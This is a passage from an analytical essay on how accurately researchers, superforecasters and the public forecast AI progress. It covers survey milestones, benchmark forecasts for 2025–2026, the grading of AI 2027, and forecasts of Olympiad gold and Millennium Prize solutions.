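Pluribus won at poker in July 2019, almost exactly on the median forecast date but two years before the date given by the median curve. If AI met the Python milestone by early 2023, the researchers' forecast was between two and eight years too late, depending on the method. A claim that researchers missed a milestone by eight years may therefore reflect the analyst's method more than the researchers' error.

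### Mathematics and the ten-year forecasts

The forecasts about mathematics were too late whichever method is used. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. A laboratory that can do that can also match the best undergraduates on contest problems with known solutions. If a year is allowed for building the system, the Putnam milestone was therefore feasible by the ten-year mark in mid-2026. The researchers had expected it to take until 2050 or later to reach a 50% chance.

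The theorem-proving milestone is less clear-cut. It requires a system that "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems fit for top journals and also comes up with the theorems. Solving open problems doesn't fully meet this requirement, because people usually pose those problems. But AI has done most of what the milestone describes, several decades before the median date.

Later surveys were closer on the Putnam contest but still put research mathematics decades away. The 2019 respondents gave the Putnam milestone a 50% chance by 2030, but put theorem-proving at 2044. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of theorem-proving by 2029 was 12%. In the 2024 survey, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054.

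These cases don't show that long forecasts about AI are usually too late, because of early-resolution bias. If a milestone forecast for 2051 has happened by 2026, we already know the forecast was too late, but we can't know that a 2051 forecast was too early until that year has passed.

The ten-year probabilities avoid this problem because they all had the same deadline. Only three of the 32 tasks, the two in mathematics and the bestseller, had a median chance of 5% or less of being feasible by 2026. At least one of the three was feasible by then, and arguably two, whereas the forecasts implied an expected total of 0.11. That is a bad result, but the same advances made both mathematical tasks possible, so it is closer to one surprise than two.

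### Early dates that slipped and late dates that moved forward

Zhang and colleagues asked about 18 of the same tasks in 2016 and 2019. The forecast dates moved later for the five tasks that had the earliest dates in 2016 (Angry Birds, telephone banking, laundry, translation and the essay). The dates for the other 13 moved earlier, by as much as 29 years for the Putnam competition.

Changes to the questions may explain part of this. Asking when a task would be "achieved" instead of "feasible" should make every date a little later, and the essay task changed to a ten-page essay for a college course. Respondents who gave probabilities now gave them for 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, which may have drawn their attention to nearer dates. But those who gave dates answered in the same form as before, and their median for the Putnam competition still fell from 35 years to 12.5. For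 most individual tasks, the change is small enough to be due to chance.

The outcomes show a similar pattern. Several of the tasks that researchers in 2016 expected AI to achieve soonest, including Angry Birds, laundry and the strategy game StarCraft, had not been achieved by Levermore's 2023 deadline. The mathematical tasks, which they expected among the last, were achieved decades earlier than forecast. Some of this pattern would appear even if the researchers had no overall bias. Any set of forecasts contains errors in both directions, so the tasks with the earliest of the 32 dates will tend to be ones whose difficulty researchers underestimated, and the tasks with the latest dates will tend to be ones whose difficulty they overestimated.

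Even short-term forecasts in these surveys could miss. Most respondents to the 2019 survey answered in September and October 2019. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of AI meeting the Atari milestone within a year was 10%. DeepMind published Agent57, an Atari-playing system, about five months later. The Atari milestone was the only one from the 2019 survey that Zhang and colleagues judged met by January 2022, while the expected number was 1.65.

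The 738 respondents to the 2022 survey gave a median of about three years for AI to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, and Levermore counted that task as met by February 2023. The median dates were also still in the future for several tasks that Levermore thought AI had already done before the survey went out. Either the researchers had not kept up with work outside their own specialities, or they used a higher standard than Levermore did. If the standards differed, part of the measured error comes from disagreement about what AI could already do, rather than from poor forecasting.

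The 2023 survey repeated most of the questions (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), and most of the forecast dates moved earlier again. In the survey's first report (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do several tasks by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and producing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's work.

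Even if every milestone forecast could be scored without dispute, the scores might not show whose forecasts of human-level AI to trust. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how soon people expected the milestones and how soon they expected human-level AI. However, each person forecast only three milestones, so the test could easily have missed a real correlation.

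## Forecasts one to two years ahead, made in 2024 to 2026

Forecasts about AI in 2050 are unlikely to be more reliable than forecasts about next year, so the accuracy of one- to two-year forecasts is a rough upper limit on how much to trust longer ones. Since late 2024, several groups have made short-range forecasts on questions with clearer answers than the milestones in the researcher surveys. These forecasts were accurate on some questions and far off on others, often within the same survey.

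### The AI Digest survey

In December 2024 the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, began asking its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Most of those who worked in AI had done so for five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

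| Question | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (problems from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
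| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Two benchmarks have two starting values because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, shortly after the survey opened. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue times twelve.)

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On Cybench the median was 20 points too low. Judging by their written reasons, some forecasters thought the benchmark sounded hard and did not extend the trend in its scores. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because they would draw attention to how good their models were at hacking. On SWE-bench Verified the median was seven points too high, partly because forecasters expected companies to train their models specifically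 for it.

Most of these forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no change, but two were not. Repeating o3's score on SWE-bench Verified would have missed by nine points, only slightly more than the median forecaster missed by. On public concern, assuming no change would have been far more accurate than the forecast of 2%.

Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year.

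Good forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third in the survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it gave its own models in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, from its framework. It raised the level for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), model autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (30%). These three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three decisions by one company are a very small test. The forecast on weapons was low because many people did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with making them.

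Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run results gave little reason to prefer either group's long-run view.

### The LEAP panel on benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The panel also includes members of the public and, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters.

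LEAP asks about dates as late as 2040 and beyond, but the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 are already partly checkable:

| Question | Forecast made | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | second half of 2025 | below 32% for most panellists | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | November–December 2025 | 14% (expert median) | at least 33% |
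| Length of software task AI can do with 80% reliability | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the worst of the three. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% a year before that date. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast exactly 40% for the end of 2025, although they answered months before Todd. On this benchmark, accuracy depended more on who made the forecast than on how far ahead they made it.

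Extending the trend would have helped, but the result depended on the starting date. Analysts often convert a percentage score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because steady progress towards 100% then looks like a straight line. The FrontierMath record rose from 2% just before o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, an increase of 3.5 in log-odds. The same increase in 2026 would bring the record to about 96%. But most of the first increase came from o3, within days of the starting point. From o3's 24%, the log-odds rose by only 0.8 over the following year. Repeating that rise gives 60% for the end of 2026, so moving the starting date by a week changes the forecast by 36 points.

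The LiveCodeBench Pro result needs more care because published scores differ. The benchmark sorts programming contest problems into three levels of difficulty. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* says that 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard ones. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. LEAP asked only about the hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025, the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

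Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025 but doesn't name the difficulty level or the problem set. It could be a later score on the hard problems or the older score on the medium ones. The safer figure is 33%, still well above the experts' 14% and Todd's own forecast of 23%.

Even that miss is less certain than it looks, because the set has only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The question counts only the best result, and the chance that at least one model scores that high rises with every model and every new set of problems. AI probably did improve faster than the experts expected, but 15 problems are too few to tell how much faster.

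The task-length question uses a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. When LEAP put the question to its panel on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

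Anthropic had announced that model on 7 April, before the survey opened, which may be why Todd says that AI reached three hours in April. Part of the error therefore came from misjudging what AI could already do, rather than how fast it would improve. An out-of-date starting point can make even a forecast for next month badly wrong, and the revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey had the same problem.

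### When AI will beat superforecasters

In a wave of LEAP published in February 2026, panellists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably become as accurate as human forecasters. Metaculus found a similar result on other questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system in summer 2026.

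The 2030 and 2033 dates now look late, and 2028 may too. None of the three has been proved wrong, because matching the benchmark is not the same as beating it. The institute's projection from the trend in scores, which pointed to late 2026, seems closer than any of the medians.

Good Judgment objects to the institute's description of superforecasters as the most "bullish" group. The benchmark compares new AI systems with a score that superforecasters earned in 2024 on different questions. The organisers adjust for difficulty, but the adjustment adds uncertainty. They also test several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat that score by luck. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates mentioned these features and thought beating the score would mean little.

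If AI passes the mark in 2027, superforecasters will have been more accurate than the experts about ForecastBench. That won't necessarily mean they were more accurate about AI, because they may have expected the test's design to produce an early win.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might develop up to the arrival of superhuman systems in 2027, with enough dates and numbers to compare with events. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 was the single most likely year, but that their median dates were later. One of them suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as a scenario at the 80th percentile for speed. On that reading, there was about a four in five chance that progress would be slower than in the scenario, so somewhat slower progress would not show that the forecast was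 bad.

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which estimates that AI advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

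The authors got 65% by sorting 15 of the predictions into categories and averaging the category results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew roughly as forecast. Progress on METR's task length was 104% of the pace in the authors' model but 66% of the pace in their published curve, which contained an error.

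By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the grade for pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also removed older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the disappointing result on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. The largest error was now in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They also saw no sign of China's government merging the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicts for mid-2026.

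Forecasts of later events depend directly on the grade. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 1.75/0.75 = 2.33 years, moving the date to mid-2027. At 65%, the date would be the end of 2027. This method assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the predicted pace.

METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which on this measure is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

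That would be a large error for a three-month forecast, but the outcome is an estimate too. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the model's forecast might have been about right if the true figure was at the lower end of that range.

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's old model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the team expected AI to replace even the best human AI researchers during 2027. If a forecast for two or three years ahead can move by more than a year in a few months, the forecasters' uncertainty must be at least that large.

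### Was nearly everyone too slow?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

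Todd includes his own five formal forecasts. Three fell within his stated ranges, and the other two (FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro) were much too low. If the ranges were meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time and the questions were independent, even a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but a gain of two points looks small.

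The evidence for his conclusion is strongest on benchmarks and revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

But Todd made the comparison before the year ended, which biases it towards his conclusion. A benchmark record can only rise, so a forecast for December can already be too low in October, but nobody can know that it was too high until the year ends. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss. Early-resolution bias is the same problem for yes-or-no questions.

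The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts look. Researchers design benchmarks such as FrontierMath to be almost impossible for current models, so scores can turn out much higher than forecast but not much lower. Forecasts about slower-moving subjects look better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

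A median forecast should also be too low half the time. In the AI Digest survey, the outcome was above the median on five of the seven numerical questions. If the questions were independent, five or more would be above the median by chance about one time in four. On two of those five, the median was almost exactly right.

A difference of a few months can decide whether a forecast counts as a miss. Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved no, so forecasters who gave it a high probability were wrong, but AI passed that level within the next nine months. Todd treats company leaders as only slightly too optimistic when events happen up to a year late, but counts the superforecasters' revenue forecast as a failure because revenue reached the predicted total five months early. The superforecasters were off by fewer months than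 some of the leaders.

Superforecasters sometimes predicted faster AI progress than other groups. Their median forecast for METR's task length was slightly higher than the experts', and they gave the earliest date for AI to beat ForecastBench.

Several forecasts erred in the opposite direction:

- The AI Digest's respondents and the authors of *AI 2027* both expected higher scores on SWE-bench Verified.
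- Both also expected AI to become a more prominent public issue than it did.
- In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections.
- On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that Epoch AI's index of overall capability would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 161, slightly behind an even pace.

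Most forecasters underestimated AI performance on the hardest benchmarks in 2026 and AI revenue in both years, but it is not true that almost everyone underestimated AI progress in general.

### Is AI an exception?

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further than Todd and calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". He argues that the best human and AI forecasters do well on most subjects but underestimate AI every year, including its progress on famous mathematics problems.

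One possible explanation is habit. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere (2023) suggested that people may learn rules from short-term questions that mislead them on longer ones, such as "things will change more slowly than you think". That rule usually works on the political questions where superforecasters built their reputations, but it fails on a benchmark where scores rise from 2% to 94% in under two years.

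If habit is the cause, the problem is the forecasters' methods rather than AI being unusually hard to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously have a good record on AI capabilities, but a much worse one on politics, geopolitics and culture. The errors in *AI 2027* about China and public opinion fit this pattern, as do Todd's later forecasts, which he says improved after he corrected his two mistakes. The speed-up of late 2026 is evidence against blaming the forecasters' methods, because the team that missed it was extending trends carefully.

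According to Alexander, some experts don't think there is an anomaly. Good forecasters can get several related questions wrong through bad luck, and the number of wrong answers then exaggerates how badly they did.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten benchmarks a 10% chance of passing some high score within a year. If the benchmarks were independent, five or more would pass in only about one year in 600. If instead all ten would pass if, and only if, a single breakthrough happened, and that breakthrough had a 10% chance of happening that year, each forecast would still be perfectly calibrated, but all ten would look badly wrong in one year out of ten.

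Statisticians have a formula for how much such evidence is worth. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, their average tells you about as much as the average of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide slightly less than two would. More benchmarks from the same year therefore add very little information.

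Nobody has measured how strongly errors in AI forecasts are correlated, but the correlation is probably high for benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that models which do well on one of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to do well on the others, perhaps because all five partly measure the same ability. Todd did not expect the faster trend to continue, which would have lowered all of his forecasts. The correlation is not perfect, though, since the AI Digest's respondents were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified in the same year.

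Counting periods instead of questions is a fairer test of the anomaly. Forecasters badly underestimated benchmark progress in three periods: the year after mid-2021, when the record on MATH jumped; the two years after the 2022 tournament; and the period covered by LEAP's forecasts for 2026. If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, and the periods were independent, the forecasts for all three would be too low one time in eight. These periods were chosen because the forecasts missed, and they leave out the good forecasts that Steinhardt and Metaculus users made for 2023, as well as the AI Digest's nearly correct medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025.

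## The same event forecast from different distances

Comparing forecasts of the same event made at different times keeps the difficulty of the question roughly fixed. People forecast two events in mathematics well before they happened: AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and it solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The comparison is still imperfect because different people made the forecasts and the questions were worded differently.

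### Olympiad gold

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, who write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In November 2021, while debating how suddenly AI would advance, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about when AI would win a gold medal.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) concerns whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be capable of winning gold within the time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky 16%.

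In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalls starting lower, at less than 4%, before he looked at actual problems and medal cut-offs. Four correct answers out of six are sometimes enough for gold, and some problems that are hard for people are easy for a specialised program. With four contests to try, an AI might well get an easy set. His forecast at least doubled because of this research, while the horizon stayed the same.

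The market was on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Soon after it opened, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%, but complained that the money would be tied up for years. Such a long wait gives traders little reason to correct a long-range price, even when they think it is wrong.

Metaculus had two related questions with stricter conditions. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an open-source system, and *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) requires a language model that the public can use. In early July 2025, the site showed the medians for both beside a third question, *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

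| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Time before the result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Christiano | 3.5 years | 8% |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky | 3.5 years | 16% |
| Early 2022 | Manifold market | 3.5 years | 58%, then 40% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | about 3 years | 2.3% |
| June–October 2022 | Experts in the 2022 tournament | about 3 years | 8.6% |
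| October 2024 | Metaculus, open-source AI | 9 months | median July 2026 |
| March 2025 | Metaculus, public language model | 4 months | median December 2025 |
| Early July 2025 | Metaculus, open-source AI | 2 weeks | median June 2026 |
| Early July 2025 | Metaculus, public language model | 2 weeks | median January 2026 |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold market | 1 week | 45% |

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July 2025. Just beforehand, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet scored high enough for gold. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-medal score under the same rules as the students, without tools or internet access (reported in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind also reached gold. The Manifold price jumped to 93%.

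The forecasts in the table made close to resolution are more accurate than those from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, while the market's 45% a week before the announcement scores 0.30. But most of that difference comes from comparing different groups of forecasters. The same market was between 40% and 58% in its first days, so its price a few days before the contest was no more accurate than it had been three and a half years earlier.

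In July 2025, traders disagreed over whether the rules required the AI to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year, so the price reflected both how likely AI was to succeed and how the market would resolve if it succeeded late.

The Metaculus dates are even harder to score because they are not forecasts of when AI would first reach gold. One question required a publicly available language model, and the other required an open-source one. OpenAI's model was neither, so both questions stayed open after the gold medal. By October 2025 their medians had moved later, to July 2026 for the public model and August 2026 for the open-source one.

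Christiano had also calculated in advance how much the result should count. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1), doubling his weight relative to Christiano's. If it didn't, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit (log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13). By the same method, the tournament's experts gained 1.9 bits relative to the superforecasters.

These are small rewards for being less wrong, since all four forecasts put the probability of gold at 16% or less. Christiano thought a smaller update would also be reasonable, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully.

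### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Todd reports that the December 2024 survey of AI researchers put the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind at about 2054. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, since it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

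The LEAP panel's question is looser in that it also counts AI that "substantially assists", provided that five specialists would agree the AI's part was important and the solution probably impossible without it. It is stricter about when a problem counts as solved. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, told the Forecasting Research Institute that the Clay institute must first recognize the solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture.

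These forecasts have different deadlines, so their probabilities can't be compared directly. One rough solution is to convert each into a constant chance per year. If P is the probability of the event by the deadline and T is the number of years until then:

chance per year = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Time before September 2026 | Forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
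| December 2024 | AI researchers | 21 months | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| January 2025 | Metaculus (14 people) | 20 months | 39% before 2030 | 10% |
| July 2025 | Two Manifold markets | 14 months | 31% and 55% before 2030 | 8% and 16% |
| August 2025 | Metaculus (18 people) | 13 months | 27% before 2030 | 7% |
| Second half of 2025 | LEAP experts | about a year | 20% by 2030 | 4% |
| Second half of 2025 | LEAP experts | about a year | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
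| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | up to 3 months | 5% by the end of 2026 | about 10% |

The last row comes from Alexander, who mentions the figure without saying exactly who gave it or when. The LEAP experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%, according to Murphy and colleagues.

The two Manifold markets titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* (capitalized differently) asked almost the same question, but their prices for 2025–2029 were 24 points apart. Differences of a few points between other rows therefore mean little.

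A larger group forecast who would solve the next problem rather than when. By November 2025, 230 people had answered isinlor's 2020 Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and they gave AI a 38% chance.

### What AI proved in autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that a smooth flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. It also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the problem has four versions. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI's system proved the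 two that amount to disproving smoothness.

The second result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compile and that two independently written checkers accept the full proof.

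The two proofs fit the forecasting questions differently. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the mathematicians coordinating them did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). That is close to AI solving the problem by itself. The Riemann hypothesis proof fits "substantially assist" better, because Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

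The questions may officially resolve No even though AI proved two of the problems in 2026. Clay had awarded no prize for either proof by early December 2026, and its two-year rule prevents it from doing so before late 2028. Mayland had noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027, so he will score almost perfectly for that date. If recognition takes seven years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the experts, who gave 20% for 2030, will also have been right to favor No.

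The wait for journal publication also accounts for part of the apparent error in the Metaculus forecast. It doesn't account for the error in the 5% forecast for 2026 if that forecast was about solving a problem, as Alexander describes it, rather than winning the prize.

### Why the shortest forecast was no better

Judged by the mathematics, the forecast made closest to the event gave it the lowest probability in the table. Yet it implies nearly the same yearly chance of a solution as the Metaculus forecast from January 2025. At a constant 10% a year, the chance of a solution is 41% over five years and 5% over six months. A forecaster who learns nothing new should therefore lower the probability as the time left shrinks.

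If the event happens within the six months, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90 and the 41% forecast has 0.35. Over many such events, the six-month forecasts would still score better on average (0.05 against 0.24), but only because their base rate is lower.

A shorter horizon helps a forecaster only if informative evidence arrives and the forecaster uses it. Some evidence arrived, including the Olympiad gold and the steep rise in FrontierMath scores during 2026. But on Metaculus, the median date for a solution to a Millennium Prize problem moved later, from December 2033 in January 2025 to August 2035 in August 2025, a month after the gold medal. There were only 14 to 18 forecasters, so a few new forecasters could have caused the change, but there is no sign that the medal moved the date earlier.

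These forecasters expected a long gap between AI solving contest problems and AI doing research. In early 2025, the Metaculus medians for a public language model winning gold and for an AI solving a Millennium problem were eight years apart. Under looser definitions, AI first reached the two milestones 14 months apart. Todd, who gave a Millennium solution a 7% chance by December 2027, says he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. Nobody could tell from high contest and benchmark scores whether that gap existed until AI began to solve important open problems.

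Other evidence appeared only in the last few weeks, and few people saw it. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's model had been in training only since late August. On 1 September the company heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set the model to work on all six that remained. It had the Navier–Stokes solution on 5 September.

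Even the people running the model were surprised. The Pioneer quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." His remark isn't a recorded forecast, but it suggests that people with inside information were still wrong a few days ahead. Forecasters in the summer couldn't have known about a model that OpenAI had not yet trained, but they could have allowed for the chance that a much stronger model would appear before the end of the year.

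A few people had come close much earlier. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. His estimate of mid-2026 was within a few months of the actual date, although a rival solved one first. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a July 2025 prediction of the progress in mathematics.

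Mayland considered Hassabis' statement his most important evidence but wondered how far to trust it. He gave a 40% chance of a solution by 2030, twice the panel's median. Company leaders know about unreleased work, but they have reasons to exaggerate, and we can't judge how often such statements come true from two successes remembered after the event.

The same selection affects both histories, because people notice these events for having happened and been surprising. If well-calibrated forecasters give each of 100 breakthroughs a 5% chance, about five will happen and their histories will each look like a bad miss, even though the forecasters correctly doubted the other 95. The two events also aren't independent, since only 16 months separate the Olympiad gold medals from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, and both came from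 the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics. Measuring average accuracy would require following every event on a list written in advance, including those that never happen.

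## Political and AI policy questions

The forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015, where the superforecasters got their name, scored forecasts on a full list of possible events written in advance, including those that never happened. The questions were about world politics, and nearly all the forecasts were for less than a year ahead. Philip Tetlock's older, smaller studies include forecasts up to 25 years ahead. AI policy questions are more like these political questions than like benchmark questions, because they also depend on what governments decide.

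### The Good Judgment Project

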